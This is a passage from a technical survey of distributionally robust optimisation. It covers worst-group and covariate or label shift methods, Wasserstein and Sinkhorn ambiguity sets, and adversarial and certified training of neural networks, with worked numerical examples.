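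*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce a support vector machine's error on the group it classifies worst. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. When extreme values are common, a larger group has more of them and so more influence on the boundary. Cutting the groups to equal size removes this advantage.

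The alternatives that keep all the data repeat a few rare examples many times or give them very large weights. *Last-layer retraining* avoids some of the risk by training the network with ERM and then refitting only its final layer on a small balanced dataset. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced the method on the grounds that ERM already learns the relevant features but weights them badly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group performance but remains vulnerable to the same misleading features. Results also depend heavily on how the data are balanced. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that balancing the classes by repeating or upweighting examples made worst-group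 accuracy collapse during long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, probably because the network memorised the rare group within the rare class. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the choice of balancing method had a large effect in last-layer retraining too.

DRO has done less well in clinical prediction. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found no method that consistently beat ERM across groups of patients, and variants of ERM with balanced sampling or separate models per group typically did better than DRO. Some groups were so small that the study could have missed real differences. Researchers still use group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses it to repair networks that are already biased, again with an unusually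 large penalty on the parameters, and *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to train language models to reason.

### When the groups are unknown

The groups are often unrecorded, and labelling them is expensive or, as with race in US lending, mostly illegal. One response is to infer them. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a network briefly, assumes that its mistakes come mainly from neglected groups, and trains a second network on data that repeats the misclassified examples many times. JTT averaged 74.1% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, while sampling the classes equally often reached 76.2%.

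JTT still needs some group labels to choose its settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) list it among the methods that require group labels for validation. Only a few methods, such as those that cluster the examples, use no group labels at all.

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. When there were no group labels for training or validation, methods designed to use groups used the classes instead. In that setting, average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. CVaR, which reweights individual examples, reached only 57.8%, consistent with the theorems of Hu and colleagues.

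The averages conceal large differences between types of shift. Balancing the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where an attribute was misleadingly correlated with the label, and by 11.9 points where some classes were rare. It made no difference where some attributes were merely rare. Reweighting cannot add groups that are missing from the training data, and accuracy fell slightly where the test data contained such groups.

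Yang and colleagues also found that validation can use class labels instead of group labels. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average compared with choosing by the true worst group, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. They warn against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone, because on several datasets the models that did best on it had lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct. In medical diagnosis, this could mean more false alarms.

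### Shifts in the inputs alone

A learner who does not know the groups might instead seek good performance on every sufficiently large group defined by the inputs. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, where the adversary may pick any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the inputs. This is a worst-case covariate shift with density ratios of at most 1/α.

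The adversary now has to weight inputs by their *conditional risk*,

r(x) = E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X = x],

which is the average loss over all the labels that input x might have. The worst case is the CVaR of r(X), the average conditional risk over the worst fraction α of the inputs. Ordinary CVaR applies the same formula to the individual losses. It is never lower, and it is higher in general unless the input determines the label.

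In the four-point example, suppose the losses 0.2 and 2.0 come from two patients with identical records, one healthy and one ill, and 0.4 and 0.6 from another such pair. The conditional risks are 1.1 and 0.5. With α = 0.5, the worst case under covariate shift is 1.1, whereas ordinary CVaR gives 1.3. To reach 1.3, the adversary would have to give the ill patient more weight than the healthy patient with the same record, which would change P(Y|X).

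In a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, a minority making up 15% of the population has noiseless labels, while the labels of the other 85% are very noisy. An adversary who can reweight individual examples mostly picks members of the majority whose labels are far off. No model can predict that noise, so training against this adversary does little for the minority. A covariate-shift adversary can't select examples by their label noise, and it gives more weight to the minority instead.

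With continuous inputs, however, nearly every input occurs only once. The data alone cannot show whether a single loss of 2.0 reflects a high conditional risk r(x) or chance. If the learner uses each loss as the estimate of r(x), the result is ordinary CVaR again. The narrower ambiguity set thus makes the worst case harder to estimate, because the worst case now depends on r(x), which the sample does not show.

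Collecting several labels per input would solve the problem. With m labels for each of n inputs, the error for a fixed model is of order 1/√n + 1/√m. Collecting several labels is feasible when different people can annotate the same sentence, but impossible when the label is a particular patient's outcome.

Otherwise the learner has to use information from nearby inputs, which requires assuming smoothness. Duchi and colleagues assume that the conditional risk is *Lipschitz*, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Inputs close to one with a high conditional risk must then have high risks too. Their method prevents the adversary from giving very different weights to nearby inputs, so a single unlucky label surrounded by low losses gets little extra weight. In the dual, this amounts to spreading each loss over neighbouring points, with a penalty that rises with distance.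 The problem remains convex for convex losses, but it has an extra variable for every pair of examples, or 100 million for a dataset of 10,000.

The constant L must be chosen as well as α. At L = 0 every input must have the same weight, so the method reduces to ERM. As L grows, the method approaches the version that reweights individual examples. If L is too small, the method can underestimate the worst case. Duchi and colleagues choose L by testing on held-out data, and in their simulations values across several orders of magnitude worked better than reweighting individual examples.

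In theory, the method needs a lot of data. In the most favourable case analysed, the error shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input features. With ten features, halving the error takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data, compared with four times for a rate of 1/√n. The error of an upper bound on the worst case shrinks like n^(−1/4) whatever the number of features, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The method also did better in simulations than the theory suggests. With 50 features, it had a lower worst-case loss than both ERM and ordinary DRO once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

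The assumption that P(Y|X) stays fixed may fail when the data omit variables that matter, such as income when predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Duchi and colleagues allow for this by assuming that knowing the missing variables would change the conditional risk by at most δ. Setting δ = 0 gives pure covariate shift. As δ grows, the adversary can reweight individual examples more freely, so the user can choose an assumption between these extremes.

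The same worst case can be used to audit a finished model. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) argues that a short list of groups is inadequate because disadvantages often arise from combinations of characteristics. It therefore estimates the smallest size α for which every subpopulation at least that large has an acceptable loss. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) studies rules for assigning treatments, and likewise distinguishes mixtures of known groups from sets that allow the whole distribution of inputs to vary.

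### Shifts in the labels alone

Label shift avoids the estimation problem because the groups are the labels. Every training example belongs to a known group, and most groups have many members, so the average loss for each label is easy to estimate without assuming smoothness. Hu and colleagues' results on Adult are an example, with the two labels as the groups.

*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) treats the harder case of many labels. A standard network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, has an average error of about 24%, but its error on some classes is as high as 80%. An adversary that could choose any label proportions would put all the weight on the worst class, as in group DRO, but nobody expects test data to contain only one class. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the label proportions within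 a KL ball around those of the training data.

Finding the exact worst proportions at every step would slow training down, so they adjust them gradually. If π is the adversary's current weight for a label and p is the label's share of the training data, the new weight is proportional to

(π · pᵃ)^(1/(1+a)) · exp(η · g),

where g estimates how much the label's loss contributes to the objective and η is a step size. Inside the ball a is zero, and the weight simply grows with the loss. Outside it a is positive, which pulls the weight back towards p. With a = 1, for example, a label that has a weight of 0.09 but makes up only 0.01 of the data drops to 0.03 before the loss term and rescaling. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, the method had lower errors than the alternatives when an adversary chose the label proportions.

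A better model can remove the need for protection against covariate shift but not against label shift. Under covariate shift, the best prediction for each input stays the same however often that input occurs, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training would be optimal for every shift in the set. Under label shift, the best prediction for an input can change. In the earlier influenza example, most people who cough have influenza only if more than one person in nine has it. No single diagnosis for a cough is best both above and below that level, so a learner that does not know how far an outbreak will spread has to compromise, however much data it has.

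## Shifts that move data points a limited distance

An adversary who can move data points can create inputs that the training data lack, such as a blood pressure slightly higher than any in the sample or a slightly darker version of a photograph. Reweighting the data by example, group or label cannot do this. The learner has to limit how far the points can move, usually with the Wasserstein distance. For some common losses, training against an adversary limited in this way is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on large model weights.

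### The cost of moving one distribution into another

Think of a distribution as a pile of earth with a total mass of 1. A *transport plan* specifies how much mass goes from each place in one pile to each place in another, and its cost is the mass moved times the distance, added up over all the moves. The *Wasserstein distance* is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = the minimum over all plans of E‖Z − Z′‖,

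where Z is the starting point of a unit of mass, with distribution P, and Z′ is its destination, with distribution Q. If one of four equally weighted points moves 2 units and the others stay put, the distance is ¼ · 2 = 0.5.

This is the first-order distance. The second-order distance is the square root of the average squared distance that points move, which is 1 in the same example. Xie's work on planning problems uses the infinite-order version, which limits the farthest move instead of the average.

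A Wasserstein set contains every distribution within a radius ρ of the training sample, including continuous ones. According to the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, early work on such sets assumed a finite list of possible outcomes. With continuous data, even computing the distance can be intractable. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that this is at least as hard as any problem in NP when one distribution is uniform on a high-dimensional cube and the other has only two points. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) nevertheless showed that finding the worst distribution in the set is tractable for many losses. Earlier methods relied on global optimisation, which was slow and could miss the worst case.

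### A separate search around each training point

The proof starts with the mass 1/n at each training point zᵢ. The adversary chooses a distribution Qᵢ over the places where this mass ends up. Both the expected loss and the transport cost are averages over the n points, so only the shared budget ρ connects one point's choice to another's. We can replace the budget with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of distance, as in the dual for f-divergences:

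λρ + (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖], where z follows Qᵢ.

For any permitted shift, this is at least as large as the expected loss. The adversary can now treat each point separately, and does best by sending all of its mass to the place where the bracket is highest. The *duality theorem* states that the lowest of the resulting upper bounds is exact under mild conditions:

worst case = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λρ + (1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖].

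As in Xie's version, there is one search per training point, but the price λ now has to be chosen as well.

Suppose there is one training point, at 0, the loss is max(0, z − 1), z cannot exceed 2, and the radius is 0.1. When λ is below ½, the best destination is 2, where the loss minus λ times the distance moved equals 1 − 2λ. When λ is above ½, the mass stays at 0. The bound is therefore 0.1λ + max(0, 1 − 2λ), which has its minimum of 0.05 at λ = ½. The adversary reaches this value by moving 5% of the mass to 2 and leaving the rest at 0. Moving the whole point by 0.1 would leave the loss at zero, because the loss is zero for z up to 1.

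### Losses that keep the search easy

Each of the n searches can still be NP-hard, as it is for some ReLU networks. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the problem becomes a finite convex program if the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions that are each concave in the data, and the possible data form a closed convex set. Subtracting λ‖z − zᵢ‖ keeps each piece concave, so any local maximum of a piece is also its global maximum. With n points and K pieces, the adversary faces nK easy searches. The hinge loss of a linear classifier, max(0, 1 − m), has two linear pieces, so 1,000 training examples lead to 2,000 searches, which the learner can combine into a single program.

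The outer problem is also tractable if the loss is convex in θ. The hinge loss of a linear classifier meets both conditions, but a neural network's loss generally meets neither. Any continuous loss on a bounded region can be closely approximated by a maximum of concave pieces, but this may take a huge number of them. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the pieces are not concave, the value of the convex program is still an upper bound on the worst case, so the simplification is an outer approximation.

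*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the other known tractable cases. The first replaces the input space with a finite grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. The second covers generalised linear models with unbounded inputs. The third covers smooth losses with a large enough penalty λ on moving data points, the approach used for deep networks.

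### From a worst case to a penalty on the weights

If the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance, and the average distance is at most ρ, then the expected loss rises by at most Lρ. This gives an upper bound for every loss:

worst case ≤ mean loss + Lρ.

Kuhn and colleagues state that the two sides are equal for the first-order distance if the loss is convex in the data and the inputs are unbounded.

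For a linear classifier with fixed labels, the hinge loss and the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) both rise by at most 1 when the margin m falls by 1. L is therefore the most the margin can fall when a data point moves one unit. It equals the *dual norm* of the weights, written ‖θ‖\*, which depends on how the learner measures distance. The table shows the result for weights (3, 4) and a radius of 0.1.

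| Cost of moving an input | Worst unit move for label 1 | Fall in margin | Added to the mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (−0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Largest change in a coordinate | (−1, −1) | 7 | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes | (0, −1) | 4 | 0.4 |

If the mean loss is 0.8, the worst case is 1.3 under Euclidean cost and 1.5 under maximum-coordinate cost. Since the added term depends only on the weights, the robust learner solves

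minimise over θ: mean loss + ρ‖θ‖\*.

This is regularised training, with the radius as the strength of the penalty, and it takes little more computation than ERM. The maximum-coordinate cost gives a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the *lasso*. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) derives the same formula for a truncated loss that is not convex in the margin. But the standard support vector machine penalises the *squared* norm, and according to *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017), a DRO problem of this form does not explain that penalty.

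The formula does not make every convex loss tractable, because L can be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with maximum-coordinate cost in which finding L means maximising a sum of absolute values over an ellipsoid, which is NP-hard.

### Rare points that move very far

The first-order distance limits only the average movement, so the adversary can move points farther by moving fewer of them. With a radius of 0.1, it can move every point 0.1 units, one point in a thousand 100 units, or one in a million 100,000 units.

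If the budget limits only the average distance moved, the worst-case squared loss on unbounded inputs is infinite. Suppose there is a single training point at 0, with loss z² and a budget of 0.1. Moving a thousandth of its mass 100 units uses the whole budget and adds 10 to the expected loss. Moving a millionth of it 100,000 units uses the same budget and adds 10,000, and the adversary can keep increasing the loss this way without limit. In linear regression with fixed labels, every model with a non-zero weight therefore has an infinite worst case under any positive budget. A robust learner would have to set all the weights to zero and ignore the inputs.

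The second-order distance solves this problem by making long moves more expensive. At a radius of 0.1, only one point in a million can now move 100 units. For linear regression with fixed labels, the worst case becomes

(√(mean squared error) + ρ‖θ‖\*)².

With a mean squared error of 4, weights (3, 4) and Euclidean cost, this is (2 + 0.5)² = 6.25.

Even a finite worst case can depend on implausibly large shifts. Suppose the classifier with weights (3, 4) has a margin of 10 on every training point, so its hinge loss is zero. If every point moves 0.1 units, the margins fall to 9.5 at worst and the loss stays at zero, but the formula adds 0.5. The adversary can get close to this value by moving a thousandth of the data 100 units, which lowers the margin on those points to −490 and raises the mean loss to 0.491. If the features are standardized, those points have moved 100 standard deviations.

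For other data, the same penalty corresponds to a mild shift. If every margin is below 1, moving every point 0.1 units in the worst direction also adds exactly 0.5. So the learner can't tell from the penalty alone whether it is guarding against a small shift in every point or a few impossible outliers. Kuhn and colleagues see the distant moves as an advantage because such moves account for "black swans", rare events with devastating consequences that the sample does not contain.

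Wang and colleagues also worry that the learner may be guarding against the wrong family of distributions. When the nominal distribution is a training sample of n points, the worst distribution needs at most n + 1 separate points, even if the real data are continuous. Discreteness alone is weak evidence that the family is wrong, because spreading each point over a tiny region hardly changes the expected loss when the loss is continuous. The distance the points move is a more serious problem.

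### Limiting where the points can go

The most direct remedy is to restrict the possible inputs. In the earlier example with loss max(0, z − 1), the worst case was 0.05 because z could not exceed 2. Without that limit, the worst case rises to 0.1, which the adversary approaches by moving ever smaller amounts of mass ever farther. For the squared loss z² with a single point at 0, limiting z to the range from −10 to 10 reduces the worst case at radius 0.1 from infinity to 1.

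For piecewise concave losses, this adds little difficulty. The program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn allows any closed convex region, with some extra variables. It remains a linear program if the pieces are linear, the region has flat sides, and distance is measured by the sum or the maximum of the coordinate changes. But the simple penalty is then only an upper bound. For other convex losses, limits on each coordinate can again require the search over exponentially many corners used in Xie's hardness proof.

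The guarantee now covers only future data that stay within the limits. This is not a problem when the limits are natural, such as 0 and 100 for a percentage. But if the learner takes the limits from the range of the training data, the set excludes some of the new inputs it was meant to include.

### Sinkhorn regularisation

Wang and colleagues instead change the distance. The *Sinkhorn distance* adds a second term to the cost of a transport plan:

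transport cost + ε · relative entropy of the plan.

The entropy term is a KL divergence from a reference plan that spreads the mass widely, so plans that send mass to a few exact locations become expensive. If the cost is half the squared distance, and the reference spreads mass evenly over the whole space, the dual is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λρ̄ + (1/n) Σ λε · ln E[exp(ℓ(z)/(λε))],

where z is the training point zᵢ plus Gaussian noise with variance ε in each direction, and ρ̄ is the radius after a correction for this noise.

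The maximum in the Wasserstein dual has become a *soft maximum*, an average that gives high losses more weight. If the loss near a training point is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the soft maximum is about 2.43 at λε = 1 and 2.93 at λε = 0.1. The learner can estimate it by drawing random inputs near each point, without finding the highest loss.

The worst distribution is now continuous. For a linear loss with slopes (3, 4) and ρ̄ = 0.005, it replaces each training point with a Gaussian cloud whose centre has moved by (0.06, 0.08), a distance of 0.1. The expected loss rises by 0.5, as before, but through a small movement of all the data. For other losses, the density around each training point is proportional to

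exp((ℓ(z) − λ · cost)/(λε)),

so the adversary favours inputs that have a high loss and are cheap to reach.

The entropy term also affects the guarantee. With a continuous reference, the set excludes the training sample, because the sample has no density. At ρ̄ = 0 the set contains only the training data blurred with Gaussian noise, so the method trains on noisy copies of the data instead of reducing to ERM. If the reference is a probability distribution, the entropy term is never negative, so a Sinkhorn set lies inside the Wasserstein set with the same transport cost and budget and protects against fewer shifts. The worst-case loss is finite only if very high losses are rare enough under the noise.

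For a fixed λ, Wang and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/δ² random draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach accuracy δ. This number is close to the best possible. Their proof assumes that the loss is bounded, is convex in θ, and does not change too quickly with θ. In their experiments on inventory, portfolios and image classification, the method did better on new data than methods using Wasserstein and KL sets.

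The search is still hard when ε is small, because the problem then approaches the Wasserstein one. At λε = 0.1, an input with a loss of 3 has almost 500 million times the weight of one with a loss of 1. If such inputs are rare, a sample will probably miss them. The logarithm of a sample average is also too low on average, so the estimate tends to understate the worst case and is an inner approximation.

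*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) draws samples from the worst distribution directly. Each sample starts at a training point, and each step moves it along the gradient towards higher loss, pulls it back towards the training point and adds random noise. Without the noise, this is gradient ascent on the Wasserstein problem, which usually needs a large λ for a guarantee. With noise, convergence requires only a smooth loss and a condition called the log-Sobolev inequality. A distribution with several peaks can satisfy this condition, although samples may take very long to move between distant peaks. The method finds a θ at which the gradient of its objective is at most g after on the order of 1/g⁶ gradient computations. A faster version needs on the order of 1/g⁴ steps, but its proof assumes unlimited samples.

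*Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) derives an exact dual for control problems with piecewise linear losses. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a neural network to generate the adversary's data within a Sinkhorn bound. The adversary can use only distributions that the network can produce, which form an inner approximation of the full set within the bound. The convergence proof for the whole procedure also assumes that the loss is convex in the learner's decision.

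### Choosing the radius or replacing the distance

In high dimensions, the radius that a guarantee usually requires shrinks very slowly as the sample grows, a problem that structured sets address. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find this radius too cautious in practice, partly because the worst-case loss can exceed the true loss even when the true distribution lies outside the set. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests several radii on held-out data. However, held-out data from the training distribution cannot show how far a future population will move.

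Fang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, avoid the slow rate by measuring distance through the losses themselves. Their set contains a distribution Q if, for *every* model the learner might choose,

expected loss under Q ≤ mean training loss + ε,

where ε is the radius, along with a limit on the size of the data. The radius can shrink roughly like 1/√n whatever the number of features.

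Fang and colleagues check a random sample of models because checking every model is impossible. Dropping the conditions for the other models can only enlarge the set, so this is an outer approximation. With piecewise linear losses, the result is a tractable conic program.

But the definition assumes much of what the learner is meant to guarantee, because the set excludes any real shift that raises at least one candidate model's expected loss by more than ε. The approach is therefore better suited to sampling error and corrupted records, which Fang and colleagues study, than to large changes in the population.

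### Which changes are cheap

Choosing a distance means assuming which changes are likely enough to guard against. Under the maximum-coordinate distance, changing every feature by 0.1 counts the same as changing one feature by 0.1. This suits a recalibrated instrument whose readings all change together. If each reading has a separate source of error, the sum of the changes may be a better distance. Units also matter, since the same numerical radius allows only a hundredth as much change in height when height is recorded in centimetres instead of metres.

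The cost of changing a label is another such claim. If it is infinite, each point keeps its label when it moves. P(Y|X) can still change, because a patient labeled "ill" can end up where all the training patients were healthy, so the shift need not be a covariate shift. The overall share of each label cannot change, however, so no radius would cover an outbreak that raises the share of people with influenza from 1% to 10%.

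*Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) sets out a convex program for logistic regression in which flipping a point's label counts as moving the point a finite distance κ. Flipping the label of a point with margin m raises its logistic loss by exactly m. For weights (3, 4), moving a point raises its loss by at most 5 per unit of Euclidean distance, so if κ is 1, flipping the label raises the loss more than moving the point one unit whenever the margin exceeds 5. An adversary with a limited budget therefore flips the labels of the most confident correct predictions first. Whether this is realistic depends on how label errors arise. Clerical mistakes can affect clear cases as easily as doubtful ones, but expert annotators are less likely to mislabel a clear case.

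Changes in group proportions can require a large Wasserstein radius. Suppose two equally large groups of patients lie 10 units apart, and one grows to 80% of the population. This shift moves 30% of the mass 10 units, so it requires a radius of 3, although its chi-square divergence is only 0.36. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 3 would also allow every patient's record to move 3 units. A learner who expects only the proportions to change would therefore do better to reweight the groups.

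## Bounded input perturbations in neural networks

The Wasserstein problem is easy for certain losses, such as those made of concave pieces, but neural network losses are rarely among them. For networks, researchers usually limit how far each input may move and search for the worst perturbation within that limit. This search is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, so they either accept a perturbation that may not be the worst or compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They can also replace the limit with a penalty that grows with the distance an input moves.

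### Norm balls and adversarial training

A *threat model* states which changes the adversary may make. The most common one for images is the *norm ball*, which allows any perturbation δ of size at most ε and leaves the label unchanged. The learner then solves

minimise over θ: the average over the training examples of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ].

Bounding the size of the perturbation δ added to each input corresponds to the version of the Wasserstein set in which no point may move farther than the radius. The size of δ is usually either the largest change in any coordinate (the *∞-norm*) or the Euclidean length (the *2-norm*).

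The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". Each image has 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and the usual limit of 8/255 in the ∞-norm lets the adversary change each value by up to 8. Such changes are often hard to see, but they reduce the test-image accuracy of an ordinarily trained network listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, from 94.78% to 0%.

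*Adversarial training* trains the network on perturbed images instead of the originals. It normally finds the perturbations by *projected gradient ascent*. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of this method. The search starts from a random perturbation inside the ball. Each step moves every input value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Suppose there are two input values, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. If the current perturbation is (7, −3), and the loss rises with the first value and falls with the second, the step leads to (9, −5), which is cut back to (8, −5). With ten steps per example, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

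Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, because its search for the worst perturbation is an inner approximation. A better attack can therefore lower a network's measured accuracy.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that three later papers found to be less robust than first reported. They recommend checking for *hardness inversion*, where a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means that its search missed perturbations that would have succeeded. In *MixTrain* (2018), Wang, Chen and colleagues chose better starting points for gradient attacks, which raised the attacks' success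 rate against adversarially trained networks by up to 40%.

RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, but AutoAttack misses some perturbations that cause errors. One network's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack and fell to 64.20% when the testers added perturbations designed for a different network.

### Upper bounds from relaxation

*Certified training* replaces the search with an outer approximation. The simplest kind, *interval bound propagation*, starts with the range of each input value and calculates the range of every unit, layer by layer. The ranges always contain the true values, but the calculation does not account for how the units depend on one another.

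Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive.

A tighter method replaces each ReLU with its convex hull, the smallest convex region containing its graph. For an input between −1 and 1, this is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). In the example, the first term is then at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, so the bound is exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general theorem that this relaxation contains every combination of activations the network can produce. The relaxation may contain combinations that no input produces, and then the bound is loose, as in the second row of the table.

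| Output for x between −1 and 1 | True maximum | Convex hull | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Training with looser bounds has generally worked better than training with tighter ones. According to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the loosest relaxations worked best because they are smoother and more continuous functions of the network's parameters. Researchers therefore tend to train with interval bounds and use tighter bounds to check the finished network. The check uses *branch and bound*, which splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases whenever the bound is too loose to determine whether the network is robust. The running time of branch and bound can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

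Training on interval bounds alone makes a network easy to certify but inaccurate. The best recent methods mix the two approximations. One of them minimises

(1 − α) · loss at the perturbation found + α · upper bound on the loss,

where α = 0 is adversarial training and α = 1 is pure interval training. If the attack finds a loss of 0.4 and the upper bound is 1.3, then α = 0.5 gives 0.85. The true worst case may lie on either side of this number, so the training objective no longer guarantees anything. The guarantee comes entirely from the check afterwards.

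### Certified and measured accuracy

De Palma adds *distillation* to this mixture. An adversarially trained network serves as a teacher, and the new network learns to reproduce the teacher's internal features while also training on the mixed loss. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with those of other methods. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation in the ball changes the classification.

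| Network | Original images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | not reported |
| Adversarial training, De Palma's teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Certified training with distillation, De Palma | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| SortNet | 54.8% | not reported | 40.4% |

The 73.7% was still the best attack-tested figure on RobustBench in April 2026. The gap between 73.7% and 40.4% can't be attributed to the proof requirement alone, because Bartoldson and colleagues used a far larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, while De Palma used seven layers and the 50,000 original images. De Palma's two networks are a fairer comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. In that comparison, certified training lowers accuracy by about 5 points under attack and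 23 points on unperturbed images.

The teacher's certified accuracy is zero because the verifier, which had ten minutes per image, could not prove robustness for any of the 500 images De Palma checked. This does not prove that the teacher is fragile, since its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.6%. The distilled network's true robust accuracy must be between 35.5% and 36.8%. With a smaller perturbation limit of 2/255, certification takes much less computation, and the distilled network reaches 81.6% accuracy on the original images and 64.6% certified accuracy.

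SortNet gets its certificates in a different way, from a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. Brau and colleagues explain the method for networks whose outputs move by at most L for each unit the input moves. In the 2-norm, the predicted class can't change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2).

If L is 1 and the two scores are 3.0 and 1.6, the prediction is safe within a radius of about 0.99. The calculation takes a single run of the network. But multiplying the limits of the individual layers usually gives a very large L. For 20 layers that each stretch distances by up to 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and the safe radius shrinks to about 0.0003. Researchers therefore build layers that cannot stretch distances and train them to keep the scores far apart. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. The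 certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, so if the network misclassifies the original image, it will make the same mistake throughout the certified region.

Making a network robust to perturbations within an ∞-norm ball usually lowers its ordinary accuracy, even when the robustness is not certified. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and finds that the loss of accuracy remains substantial. Robust networks matched or beat the ordinary reference in only one of its CIFAR-10 tests, which used 2-norm perturbations of size 0.5.

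### Replacing the radius with a penalty

Sinha and colleagues make the search itself easier. They replace the radius with a penalty, so the adversary pays γ times a cost c(z, z₀) for moving a data point from z₀ to z. The learner minimises the average of

φ(θ; z₀) = the maximum over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, z₀)].

By Wasserstein duality, the exact worst case for radius ρ is the minimum over γ of γρ plus the average of φ. Sinha and colleagues fix γ in advance instead of minimising over it, so the learner chooses the penalty for movement and finds out only afterwards which radius it corresponds to.

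The advantage is that a large enough penalty weight γ gives the adversary's objective a single peak. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is now the *smoothness constant* of the loss, and let the penalty be γ times half the squared Euclidean distance. In any direction, the loss curves upwards by at most L, while the penalty curves the objective downwards by γ. If γ exceeds L, the objective curves downwards everywhere by at least γ − L. It is then *strongly concave*, and gradient ascent approaches its only peak quickly.

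Take the loss z² and a single data point at z = 1, with cost ½(z − 1)². The slope of the loss is 2z, which changes by 2 per unit, so L = 2. For γ = 4, the adversary maximises

z² − 4 · ½(z − 1)² = z² − 2(z − 1)².

The slope of this expression is 4 − 2z, so the peak is at z = 2. The loss there is 4 and the penalty is 2, which makes φ equal to 2. The point has moved one unit, at a cost of ½. For a radius of ½, the certificate is therefore

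γρ + φ = 4 · ½ + 2 = 4.

No distribution within a transport cost of ½ from the data point has an expected loss above 4, and moving the whole point to z = 2 reaches this bound exactly. Gradient ascent finds the peak easily. With a step size of ¼, it moves from z = 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving the remaining distance each time.

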